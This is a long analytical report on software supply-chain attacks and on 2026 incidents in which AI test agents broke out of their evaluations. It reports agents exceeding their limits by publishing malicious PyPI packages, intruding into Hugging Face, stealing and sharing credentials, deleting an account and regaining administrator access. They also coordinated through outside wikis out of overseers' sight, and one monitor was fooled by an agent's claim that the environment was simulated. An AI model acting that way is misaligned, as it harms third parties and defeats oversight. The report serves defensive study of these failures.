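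Three quarters of the reports that Birsan's packages sent back came from npm, partly because JavaScript names were easier to find. That share therefore doesn't measure how dangerous npm was compared with the other registries. One install at each of 35 companies would hardly show among the automated downloads that any new package receives, yet the companies evidently took the access seriously. Microsoft paid him $40,000 for the discovery, and Apple, PayPal and Shopify paid $30,000 each.

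Language models kept recommending a package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist on PyPI, so Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Lasso, uploaded an empty package with that name. Lanyado reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it received more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months. He had also uploaded a package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from scanners.

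That comparison is sensible, since mirrors and scanners fetch new packages whatever their names. But it doesn't correct for automated builds, which fetch a package repeatedly once someone has written its name into a script. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reports that Lanyado created the package in December 2023 and that by February the instructions for a project from the Chinese company Alibaba told users to install it. Some of the later downloads may have come from people who followed those instructions and never asked a language model.

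The download total is also uncertain. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, about half of Lanyado's figure, and says their cause is unclear. The lower figure may be older. The evidence supports no figure more precise than "tens of thousands of downloads", and an empty package has no code to record how many machines installed it.

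| Researcher | Kind of name | Result | What the result leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tschacher | About 200 misspelled or mistaken names | 45,334 executions from 17,289 addresses | Number of organisations, and machines that could not report back |
| Birsan | Companies' internal names | More than 35 organisations | Number of machines in each |
| Lanyado | One name invented by language models | 15,000 or 30,000 downloads | Installs and organisations |

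Birsan's result is the smallest number in the table but the clearest evidence of serious exposure, because it identifies who was exposed.

### The LiteLLM attack

The attackers obtained a publishing credential through Trivy, a compromised security tool that LiteLLM's build system used. On 24 March 2026 they uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both contained code that stole passwords, keys and other credentials.

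The forecasting company FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. FutureSearch explains that the package had reached one of its machines automatically, because a helper program for a coding tool depended on LiteLLM without requiring a specific version. A bug in the malware made the attack visible by overloading machines. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* concludes that the theft would have gone unnoticed without the bug.

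Sources differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) gives at least two hours, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours. The two shortest figures are hard to reconcile with PyPI's timeline of 2 hours 32 minutes, because they would mean the package was quarantined before PyPI received the first report. LiteLLM itself warned that anyone who installed the package as late as 16:00 UTC might be affected.

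PyPI's count of 119,000 downloads covers the whole period and averages about 780 a minute. FutureSearch counted 46,996 in the first 46 minutes, or about 1,020 a minute, so the rate seems to have been higher at the start. More than half of the downloads had probably happened before PyPI received the first report, so even an instant quarantine then would have come too late for most of the machines that fetched the package.

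### How many of those downloads caused harm

FutureSearch found that version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM ran the malware as soon as someone installed it, whereas 1.82.7 ran it only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component. PyPI's statement that the malware ran on installation is therefore true only of 1.82.8. Version 1.82.7 accounted for 14,532 of the downloads that FutureSearch counted, or 31%. Many programs use LiteLLM without the proxy component, so an unknown share of those downloads never led to the malware running.

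FutureSearch also treats the 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 through pip as 23,142 environments in which the malware ran. This is too exact because, although the figure excludes mirrors that use their own software, some scanners use pip, and one download may have been cached and installed several times. One company's build server may also have created hundreds of these environments.

Neither PyPI nor FutureSearch gives a number of affected organisations. If organisations averaged ten downloads each, 119,000 downloads would represent about 12,000 organisations; at 100 each, they would represent about 1,200. The published logs don't show which estimate is closer.

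### Which installation habits protected users

Most people who installed LiteLLM that morning probably did not get a malicious version. PyPI estimates that machines normally install the package 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. It compared that rate with downloads during the attack and concluded that 40–50% of installs took whatever version was newest.

That share depends on the normal number of daily downloads. The weekly range averages 2.1 to 2.9 million a day, but Trend Micro reports 3,408,615 downloads on a single day, perhaps because automated builds run more often on working days. The attack took place on a Tuesday, so if 3.4 million was a typical weekday total, the malicious versions accounted for only about a third of downloads.

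Most of the machines that avoided the malicious releases were set to install a specific version. A programmer can pin a package by naming the exact version to install, or use a lock file, which records the exact version of every package along with a checksum that exposes any change to the package file. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, by the software company Comet, reports that Comet audited its own code and found that lock files had completely protected the projects that used them. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the program with everything it needs, were also safe because the image used pinned packages.

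FutureSearch examined the 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM. Of these, 209 pinned a safe version and another 74 set an upper limit that excluded the malicious ones. The remaining 2,054, or 88%, would have accepted a malicious version. That is much higher than the estimated share of installs that took one, but the 88% is a share of packages, not installs, so a little-used package counts as much as a popular one. A company's lock file can also hold LiteLLM at a safe version even if the package that needs it would accept any.

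A lock file protects the programmer's own builds but not people who install the programmer's library, because their installers select dependency versions without using that file. These users could therefore receive the malware even if the library's author used a lock file.

In October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that the malicious version was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. This time the project's own release system also published malicious container images, which LiteLLM removed at 14:20. People running the official image had been protected in March, but anyone who fetched the new image in October was exposed. LiteLLM says that users who stayed on an earlier version were safe.

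PyPI's counts do not include images fetched from a container registry, so they would understate the reach of the October attack even if every PyPI download led to exactly one install. Neely (2026) observed in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that ten days after the attack, nobody knew how many systems had installed the malicious version.

### New names and popular names

The LiteLLM attackers replaced the newest version of a package that existing build scripts were already downloading many times a second, so they did not need to attract new users. At the rate of that attack, 15 downloads took about one second. A registry that relies on reports cannot respond that fast, so the number of systems reached through a popular package depends mainly on how many people use it and how many of them have pinned it to a specific version.

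A package with a new name starts with no users, so if it is removed within an hour, usually only automated systems have fetched it. If it stays up, people may begin to rely on it, as happened when Alibaba included Lanyado's package in its instructions. Quick removal is therefore more effective against a new package than against a hijacked popular one.

People or machines may already be requesting a package name before anyone publishes it, as they were for the packages that Tschacher, Birsan and Lanyado published. This could also happen with a test agent's package. The agent on PyPI took its idea from a document about a fictional company's software, and if a real company had used the same name for an internal package, its machines might have installed the agent's version automatically. Test designers cannot assume that an invented name is unused, since another of Irregular's exercises had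 already given a fictional company a name that matched a real website.

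## What remains after removal

After a registry removes a harmful package, nobody can install it from there. But copies elsewhere remain, stolen credentials keep working, and malware that has already moved into other packages continues to spread. The people affected may not know that anything happened.

### Surviving copies

The best counts of surviving copies come from mirrors. In *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gathered the names of malicious packages from research collections, security companies and blogs, then searched 23 public mirrors (five of npm, 12 of PyPI and six of RubyGems) for the files. They treated a package as malicious only if its registry had removed it, so any file they found in a mirror was still available after the removal.

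Zhou and colleagues obtained 9,003 of 23,425 packages, or 38%, but many of those came from research collections that already included the files. Security companies and blogs listed 12,962 packages, mostly by name and version only, so the files the team obtained for 2,471 of them, about 19%, probably came from mirrors. Roughly one removed package in five was therefore still available from a public mirror. The true share may be higher, because the team did not search the mirrors of some registries, and outsiders cannot search the private mirrors that companies run.

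Zhou and colleagues explain that mirrors lag behind the registries they copy. A mirror that repeats the registry's deletions will remove a deleted package at its next update, but one that only adds files will keep the package until the operator deletes it. Many mirrors may never have copied the test agent's package, since it was on PyPI for less than an hour.

Some systems keep removed code on purpose. Go's public proxy stores copies of packages so that programs that use them still build after an author deletes the original. This also preserves malware, and Bae and Yagemann found that the proxy still held nearly all the malicious packages that had disappeared from GitHub.

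Installed copies are more numerous than mirrored ones and harder to find. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Supply Chain Attack*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that malware from the brief September 2025 attack on the chalk and debug packages had a prevalence of about 10% in Wiz's monitoring data. Each owner had to find and delete their own copies.

A container image keeps its contents as they were on the day of the build. If the build included a malicious package, every machine that starts from the image gets the package too, even if the registry removed it months earlier. There seems to be no good count of images that contain removed malware, but leaked credentials persist in the same way and have been counted. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports on a scan of private image stores that their owners had exposed by mistake. Of the images scanned, 18% contained credentials,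 and 15% of those credentials still worked.

In July, one of OpenAI's agents got an image it controlled stored in the company's internal package cache under the name of a trusted image. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had run it. But deleting the public original would have left the cached copy for the next machine that requested the trusted image.

Deleting a public repository also leaves its public forks, which are copies under other people's accounts, in place. GitHub can find the forks on its own platform, but not copies that people have downloaded to their computers. In AISI's test, one run created 145 repositories and 33 releases on GitHub, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. AISI could list these from its logs, but the logs would not show who had copied them.

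Deleted web pages can survive in web archives and in a site's own edit history, from which researchers rebuilt the agents' messages on DseWiki. These copies are useful evidence, and a tester should save a private copy of everything before asking a platform to delete it. OpenAI preserved its agents' files before removing them from a third company's public storage platform, and found Hugging Face credentials among them.

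A surviving copy does the most harm when it contains someone else's private data. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face can delete the public dataset, but anyone who downloaded it before that still has the rows. Another agent encrypted a private archive before putting it in a public dataset, so a copy is probably useless to anyone without the key.

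### How long stolen credentials work

Many leaked credentials keep working for years. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, regularly retests a set that it first confirmed as valid in 2022. According to its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. At that pace, half of the remaining credentials would still work after about eight years or more.

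Most owners who revoke a leaked credential seem to do so early. GitGuardian found that 77% of the valid credentials it detected in 2025 still worked, compared with 70% for 2024, 66% for 2023 and 64% for 2022. If those years are comparable, owners revoked nearly a quarter within months and another 13% of the total over the next three years. According to GitGuardian, teams put off replacing a credential because doing so can break the software that relies on it.

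These figures are probably too pessimistic for the victims of a test agent. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, and its sample consists of credentials that people left in public code, often without realising it. Knowing that an intruder has a credential gives its owner a much stronger reason to replace it. Hugging Face had already replaced two of its stolen credentials when OpenAI first contacted it about them.

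The second Shai-Hulud attack, which spread through npm in November 2025, better shows what happens after owners are warned. News of it broke on 24 November. Rankiteo's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 NPM malware attack exposed up to 400,000 dev secrets*, a reposted press report, cites a Wiz finding that more than 60% of the stolen npm tokens still worked on 1 December. By 28 December, owners or platforms had revoked over 90% of the npm tokens and over 95% of the GitHub tokens, according to Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*. Credentials for cloud infrastructure and AI services were still exposed.

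How long a stolen credential stays usable probably depends on who can revoke it. GitHub can cancel its own tokens and npm's in bulk, without waiting for thousands of owners to act. A cloud provider may hesitate to cut off a key that a customer's live service is using, and only the customer can change the password to its own database. A tester whose agent has stolen credentials should therefore contact the platforms that issued them as well as the owners.

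Clean-up is harder when the compromised machine is a build runner, an often temporary machine that runs automated builds. GitGuardian found that 59% of the machines compromised in the November attack were build runners. A company may discard such a machine minutes after the theft, along with the best evidence of which credentials it held. Among all the compromised machines, 44% held more than ten credentials and 5% held over 100, so the owner may have to replace many credentials without a reliable list of them.

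Agents can also use old leaks to gain access. On 10 July, an OpenAI agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Such datasets often contain text and code collected from the web, including any credentials people left there. *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) cites a scan by Truffle Security that found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public Hugging Face datasets. Deleting the web page where a key first appeared leaves these copies in place, but revoking the key makes them all useless.

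### Attacks that spread by themselves

A worm is malware that spreads from one victim to the next without further work by the attacker. The two Shai-Hulud worms used credentials from infected machines to publish infected versions of packages that the victims maintained. Removing one infected package therefore did not stop the attack if the worm had already reached another maintainer.

The first worm appeared in mid-September 2025. Rankiteo counted 187 compromised npm packages, probably an early figure, while GitHub said it had removed more than 500. *Shai-Hulud* (ramimac, 2025), an analysis from 19 September, confirmed 36 repositories of one type that the worm created and traced the vast majority to two infected packages.

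ramimac found that the attacker had started the worm partly with npm tokens stolen in the s1ngularity attack a few weeks before. The takedown in that attack had been quick, but some of the stolen tokens still worked weeks later. ramimac also notes that a collection point for the worm's stolen data shut down quickly, but the data could still be read in GitHub's build logs.

The November worm was much larger. The counts in the table come from Wiz, the press report that Rankiteo reposted, and Valadon and Ferry's GitGuardian analysis, *Shai-Hulud 2.0*, which also appeared under that title in Security Boulevard (2025).

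| What the worm affected | Count | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| npm packages | 621 | Valadon and Ferry |
| GitHub accounts | About 350 in an early count | Wiz |
| GitHub repositories | Over 25,000 in the same count, later over 29,000 | Wiz and Wiz |
| Machines | Over 12,000 | Wiz |
| Credentials exposed, unfiltered | About 400,000 | Rankiteo |
| Credentials that still worked when checked | 2,298, 3,760 or about 10,000 | Valadon and Ferry, Security Boulevard and Rankiteo |

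The repositories contained stolen data that the worm had published, and one account could have dozens of them, so the number of repositories is a poor guide to how many people were affected. Wiz believes that the 12,000 machines in its count cover almost everyone affected. The three counts of working credentials come from different checks, and the largest probably includes duplicates. All three are likely to be lower than the number of credentials that worked when they were stolen, since GitGuardian noted that owners seemed to have cancelled many before it tested them.

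The worm also outlasted the main clean-up. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* reports that it kept spreading after the first wave, but much more slowly. On 23 December, a month after the news broke, Wiz told the AsyncAPI software project that an infected version of its code editor extension was still on Open VSX, a separate extension registry. The project published a clean version the next day. Editors that had installed the infected version updated automatically, which ended most of the remaining infections.

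That repair worked because the project replaced the extension instead of only deleting it. A clean release with a higher version number can reach people who already installed the infected one, if their software updates itself. Replacement is less useful for a package that a test agent created, because nobody has a reason to keep a clean version of it.

No test agent released a worm in the disclosed incidents, but agents did pass access to one another. Stopping an agent that stole a credential is not enough if it has left the credential where another agent can read it. The 14 credentials that the OpenAI agent found became available to agents in later evaluations through the internal message board. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the package cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's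 staff disabled 311 internal repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

### How long victims went without knowing

A victim who doesn't know about a theft won't revoke anything. The time during which a stolen credential can do harm therefore has three parts:

time usable = time until someone notices + time until the owner knows + time until the owner revokes it

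The table gives the dates for the first two parts in the main test-agent incidents of 2026.

| Incident | When agents acted | When the tester noticed | When the tester told those affected | When the public learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early Opus 4.6, attack on an outside system | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Opus 4.7, attack on a real company | April or later | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
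| Mythos 5, package on PyPI | April or later | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic research model, attack on outside systems | Probably June | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, DseWiki | 24 May to 2 July | Probably 21 June | Had not told the wiki's host by 9 September | 4 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Alert on 19 July, link found on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
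| AISI, GitHub | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Before publication | By 5 August |

Some of these dates are inferences. Anthropic said only that the earliest of its first three incidents dated to April. The June date comes from the research model's reasoning, where June 2026 appears as the date on the systems it could see. The DseWiki date is the day visitors from OpenAI addresses appeared on the site. AISI had published its report by 5 August, when Willison (2026) linked to it.

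Anthropic's January case took the longest to discover. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It then broke into a third party's system, collected more credentials, read one person's private information and changed the system's settings to make it easier to access. Anthropic missed this in its July search of about 141,000 transcripts because the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. It found the case in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The owner may therefore have been running a less secure system for about seven months without knowing it.

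Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring about Anthropic's past tests, but the search came too late to shorten the delay.

In the Anthropic and Hugging Face cases, the testers took much longer to notice an incident than to tell those affected. Anthropic found its first three incidents on a Friday and began notifying the organisations the following Monday. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked the intrusion to its own agents.

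Testers also depended on one another's disclosures. According to OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a repost of Hugging Face's statement, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents and disclosed this on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to start checking its own tests two days later. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and without Hugging Face's detection they might have remained unaware for much longer.

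OpenAI's silence about DseWiki is harder to defend. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* reports that outside researchers discovered the activity in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents. By then, OpenAI had probably known for about two months. OpenAI told Reuters that the episode was unrelated to Hugging Face and that it had acted in good faith. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to misalignment cases it had already described, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases.

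The lack of a standard may explain why OpenAI published nothing, but OpenAI could still have emailed the wiki's operator. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer, hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki. On 9 September, 80 days after the visits from OpenAI addresses, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that Leitner said OpenAI had not contacted him. OpenAI did not directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting site owners.

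The number of people OpenAI should have contacted is also unclear. One researcher counted 18 further sites, and the group that had uncovered DseWiki counted 23. The sites included wikis, text storage sites, personal websites and link shorteners at two universities. Reuters could not verify every site, but all the researchers it spoke to put the number above ten. Many were obscure, and their owners may find old agent messages years from now without knowing where they came from.

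### Which delay determined the harm

The time to removal mattered least for the PyPI package. The agent entered the security vendor's database soon after publication, probably before anyone could have warned the vendor. The leaked credentials may have kept working until Anthropic told the vendor, on 27 July or later. The potential damage depended on how long Anthropic took to detect the incident, which was at least several days and perhaps more than three months.

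The detection delay also mattered most in the attack by Opus 4.7, this time because a long delay can make a repairable loss permanent, even if the agent does nothing more. The agent deleted a user's account, which the company could restore only from a backup. Many companies keep backups for a limited time. If this one kept them for 30 days and the deletion happened in April, the last backup containing the account would have expired about two months before Anthropic called. Logs also expire, and without them a victim cannot tell what an intruder read.

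The irreversible harm at Hugging Face was that agents copied private data between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's response limited what the agents could do with the stolen credentials afterwards, and OpenAI's alert on 19 July came too late to make a difference. OpenAI's first warning came on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, when its staff linked suspicious network activity to the same type of evaluation. The person on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The delay that mattered was between this warning and OpenAI's decision to stop, and OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

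In AISI's test, the deception and lost time grew for as long as the agent could write to people, so the irreversible harm depended on the three days before the alert. AISI then contained the incident in an hour, which limited any further harm.

On DseWiki, too, the time lost depended on when OpenAI stopped its agents. The operator spent hours cleaning up, according to Leitner. The moderator had noticed the messages two weeks before the flood of edits in mid-June, but could not tell whose agents were responsible or whom to ask to stop them. If OpenAI had noticed the messages the same day and stopped its agents, the wiki would have avoided most of the edits.

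## Calculating an upper limit on the harm

Before a run, a tester doesn't know how long a harmful package would stay up, who would install it or what would be on their machines. The tester can still combine what is known about each into one estimate, and find out which unknown matters most.

### The formula

The calculation starts with the number of systems reached, and it has to add up installations over time. In symbols:

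N = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r₁ is the number of systems that install the package in the first hour, r₂ the number in the second, and so on. T is the number of hours the package is available, including from mirrors. N is the total number of installs. If the hourly rate is a constant r, then N = r × T.

Many of those installations do no lasting harm, so two more factors reduce the total:

H = N × d × s

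- d is the chance that the code runs on a machine that isn't disposable, meaning one that holds or can reach something of value.
- s is the chance that such a run exposes something that nobody can restore, such as private records.
- H is the expected number of irreversible losses.

Suppose six systems an hour install a package for ten hours, half of those systems are not disposable, and one in ten of that half exposes something irreplaceable. Then H = 60 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3 losses. The formula weights every loss equally, so a stolen customer database and a stolen email address each count as one.

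To calculate an upper limit, a tester uses the highest value of each factor that the evidence allows, rather than the most likely value used for a best estimate. The tester sets any unmeasured probability to 1. The result is still weaker than a limit that a physical or network barrier enforces. For example, a method for calculating 95% upper limits can give a number that is too low up to one time in 20.

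### The package on PyPI

Fifteen systems installed the package from Anthropic's agent in about an hour, and Anthropic believes that security vendors ran all of them. If so, no ordinary users installed it, but the upper limit on the harm is above zero because an ordinary user might install a similar package next time.

Suppose ordinary users install such a package independently, and that m of them do so on average while it is up. The chance of seeing no installations is then e^(−m), which falls to 5% when m is about 3. A higher average would make that result even less likely, so the 95% upper limit is about three ordinary installations per hour.

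The hourly figure depends on how long the package was available. Boyd, an online researcher, identified a likely package. Hakan checked it against public records, which show that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes of publication. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws and malware in open-source software, supports that identification. It lists three versions, as Anthropic does, and names Anthropic's agent as the creator. Its publication time is 11:43 UTC on 18 July, about 16 minutes after the creation time in the PyPI records that Hakan used.

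If the package was up for 18 minutes with no installations, the upper limit is ten installations an hour, because a shorter period without an installation is weaker evidence that installations are rare. For a repeat of the same release that lasts just as long, the limit is three installations, regardless of how long the package was up.

Hakan also gives a hypothetical figure. The established package that the agent's package imitated had 778,243 downloads that day. If 1% of them had gone to the malicious package instead, it would have been downloaded about 7,800 times. The evidence suggests that 1% is much too high. At that day's average rate, the established package had about 9,700 downloads in 18 minutes, and the limit of three is 0.03% of that. The share could grow if a package stayed up long enough for people to start recommending it.

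Both limits assume that installations arrive independently, but they often don't. If a company adds a package to a script that starts 50 build machines, 50 installations arrive together. The limit of three would then apply to companies, and the number of machines could be 150.

The limits also depend on Anthropic's belief about who owned the 15 systems. If one of them belonged to an ordinary user, the limit for a repeat would rise from 3 to 4.7. In July, Anthropic had identified only one of the 15 as a scanner. If the other 14 all belonged to ordinary users, the limit would be about 22.

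Counting only ordinary users would miss the harm that occurred, because the agent got into a live database with credentials from a scanner. The scanner's machine was a sandbox, but it was not disposable in the sense used to define d. One such machine in 15 is 7%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 32%. If we count losses directly, regardless of who suffers them, the one observed loss gives an upper limit of 4.7 losses per release of this kind.

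The AISI incident adds little evidence about d. According to the technical report that Willison excerpts, a suspicious outsider tested the agent's malicious code in a sandbox, and the agent briefly had access to that sandbox. The agent is not known to have obtained anything of value there, but one harmless result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%.

### A popular package

A package with three million downloads a day has 125,000 an hour, or some 8,000 times the 15 systems that ran the agent's package. That comparison makes four assumptions:

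- Each download reaches a different system, and the code runs there.
- Everyone who installs the package gets the malicious version.
- Downloads arrive evenly through the day.
- The agent can publish under the popular name at all, which no test agent has done in the disclosed incidents.

The second assumption is certainly too pessimistic. After the LiteLLM attack, PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installations took the newest version, which would reduce the hourly figure to between 50,000 and 62,500. The attack averaged about 47,000 downloads an hour, roughly 3,100 times the 15.

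The remaining factors are much less certain. The table shows the calculation for one hour, first with low guesses and then with the highest possible values.

| Step | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloads in the hour | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| Share that take the newest version | 40% | 50% |
| Downloads per separate system | 100 | 1 |
| Systems reached (N) | 500 | 62,500 |
| Chance that the machine isn't disposable (d) | 10% | 100% |
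| Chance of an irreversible exposure (s) | 1% | 100% |
| Irreversible losses (H) | 0.5 | 62,500 |

Only the first two rows are based on any measurement. The low values in the other rows are guesses, and they account for nearly all of the difference between 0.5 and 62,500 losses. Using the scanners' 7% for d would not help, because scanners exist to run suspicious code, while programmers' computers and build servers usually hold working credentials.

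An upper limit has to use the values in the right-hand column until someone measures these factors. Even 62,500 isn't quite a maximum, because one download into a company's cache can supply many machines. That number is too large to be a useful limit on a test, and a tester can reduce it only by making sure the agent cannot publish under a popular name.

### When one compromise leads to others

So far, the calculation has assumed that the harm stops with the systems that installed the package. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use stolen keys to compromise further packages, which yield more keys. Let R be the average number of further compromises that each compromise causes, and let C be the number of initial ones, which is N × d. The first round of spread adds C × R compromises, the second adds C × R², and so on:

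total = C × (1 + R + R² + R³ + …) = C ÷ (1 − R)

The last step works only if R is below 1. With spread included, the expected number of irreversible losses becomes:

H = N × d × s ÷ (1 − R)

This assumes that s is the same for the later victims as for the first ones.

If R is 0.5, 100 initial compromises become 200 in total. At 0.9 they become 1,000, and at 0.99 they become 10,000. A small error in R therefore changes the total much more when R is close to 1 than when it is low. Once R reaches 1, each round is on average at least as large as the one before, so the expected total has no finite limit. In practice the attack would eventually run out of vulnerable systems or someone would stop it, but the tester cannot use either to calculate a reliable limit before the run.

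The average can also mislead when R is below 1. Suppose the number of further compromises caused by each victim follows a Poisson distribution. With R at 0.9, a single initial compromise leads to an average total of ten, including the first, but the standard deviation is 30 because most chains end almost at once and a few become very long.

There is too little evidence to estimate R for test agents. Anthropic describes no further victim that its agent reached through the security vendor's database. One compromise that led to no others puts the 95% upper limit on R at about 3, which does not rule out unlimited spread. Three independent compromises that led to no others would lower the limit to just below 1. For human attackers, R has sometimes been above 1. The Shai-Hulud worms reached hundreds of npm packages, apparently from a small number of starting points, and could not have grown like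 that without an R above 1.

R depends on how quickly people respond as well as on the malware itself. After another attack exposed PyPI credentials in compromised code repositories, PyPI revoked the credentials and found no evidence of misuse. Each credential revoked in time removes one possible successor. R is therefore likely to be highest in the first hours, before anyone knows of the theft, and an average over the whole episode can hide this early period of rapid growth.

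### How often agents act this way

H is the harm from one run in which an agent publishes something harmful. To plan a programme of tests, the tester also needs f, the share of runs in which this happens. The expected harm over M runs is M × f × H.

Anthropic and AISI have both published enough to calculate a rate, and the two differ by a factor of more than 11,000.

| Runs | What counts as a case | Cases | Rate | 95% interval |
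| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, runs that could have reached the internet | Publishing a malicious package | 1 of 141,006 | 7 per million | 0.2 to 40 per million |
| AISI, all seven models | Any action outside the test's scope | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | The same | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| AISI, the other five models | The same | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

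The interval for Anthropic comes from an exact method, which suits a single event. The AISI intervals come from Wilson's method, a common approximation. The exact method would widen AISI's overall interval slightly, to about 4–15%.

Combining the two sets would give 11 cases in 141,128 runs, or 78 per million. This combined rate is 11 times Anthropic's and about a thousandth of AISI's, so it is not a good estimate for either organisation's tests.

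The two rates measure different events. If AISI's count included only the run that opened the malicious pull request, its rate would be 0.8%. The tasks also differed. AISI ran two related challenges, and some runs used the faulty prompt that ruled out the intended solution. Anthropic's runs covered many evaluations, and Anthropic does not say how many were as hard as AISI's challenges. AISI probably also used Mythos 5 in a higher share of its runs, though Anthropic has not said how many of its 141,006 runs used that model.

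Internet access probably matters even more. AISI gave its agents an open connection. Anthropic counted runs in which the model could have obtained one, and the model may never have tried in many of those runs. An agent that stays inside the simulated network cannot publish anything, but its run still counts in the denominator.

AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading of a small set of runs. Anthropic's first search was automated and missed an incident. Its second covered roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. A single publication gives a rate of one in 141,006, one in 9.2 million or one in 481 million, depending on the denominator. The largest denominator makes the behaviour look about 3,400 times rarer than the smallest does, mainly because it includes many transcripts from tasks unrelated to hacking.

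A controlled comparison would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. In 150 runs, the rate was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high for ordinary tests, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Still, they make it hard to treat 7 per million as a property of Mythos 5, because the rate seems to depend mostly on whether the agent is stuck and what it can reach.

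The intervals in the table also assume that the runs were independent. At AISI, later agents reused earlier agents' GitHub accounts, so conduct in one run made the same conduct in later runs more likely. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated the Hugging Face intrusion over several days through a shared message board. If such links made AISI's 122 runs equivalent to only 61 independent runs, the interval would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%. If all the agents in a test can read one another's messages, the whole test may be closer to a single run.

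A programme of 10,000 runs would be expected to produce 0.07 cases at Anthropic's rate, with an interval of about 0.002 to 0.4, and about 820 at AISI's. A tester should use the rate measured under the conditions most like its own, and expect it to change with the next model. These rates don't affect the worst harm a single run can do. To calculate an upper limit on that harm, the tester has to assume that the agent will publish, and set f to 1.

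### Where the estimate fails

The formula uses averages, and a few very large losses can make up most of an average. Suppose 99 of every 100 compromises cause a loss of one unit each and the other causes a loss of 10,000. The true average is about 101 units, but a sample of 15 compromises has an 86% chance of containing no large loss, and a tester who saw such a sample would estimate the average at 1. The 15 systems on PyPI are a sample of that size, so they provide almost no information about losses that happen once in 100 compromises. To set an upper limit on those losses, a tester has to look at what the reachable machines hold.

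The calculation also assumes a single release, but agents try again. If an agent published a new package every hour for 34 hours, and each package had an upper limit of three ordinary installations, the limit for the run would be 102. Each release would also be another chance to reach a scanner that holds live credentials.

It is hard to predict how long an agent will continue. Anthropic's internal research model stopped attacking a company after recognising that the company was real. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions at a time, the model stopped in 5.5% of the replays. If each stretch of ten actions had the same independent chance of stopping, the model would continue for about 180 actions on average. If each decision instead depends strongly on earlier ones, a model that has decided to continue could do so indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is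 closer to the truth, so a tester can't rely on the agent to stop, but can limit the number of attempts by setting a time limit on the session.

The counts also leave out cases that nobody has found. If a search catches only some of the cases, the true rate is the observed rate divided by the share it catches. Anthropic's second search found all four incidents already known to the company, but that result is compatible with a search that catches as few as 47% of cases. At 47%, the upper end of Anthropic's interval would rise from 40 to about 84 per million.

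The real c could be lower still, because cases already found are probably easier to find than the rest. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the PyPI run because it relied on the agent's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A search that relies on what agents write about their own actions may therefore be most likely to miss the agents that are most confident their actions aren't real.

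## Controls in the test environment

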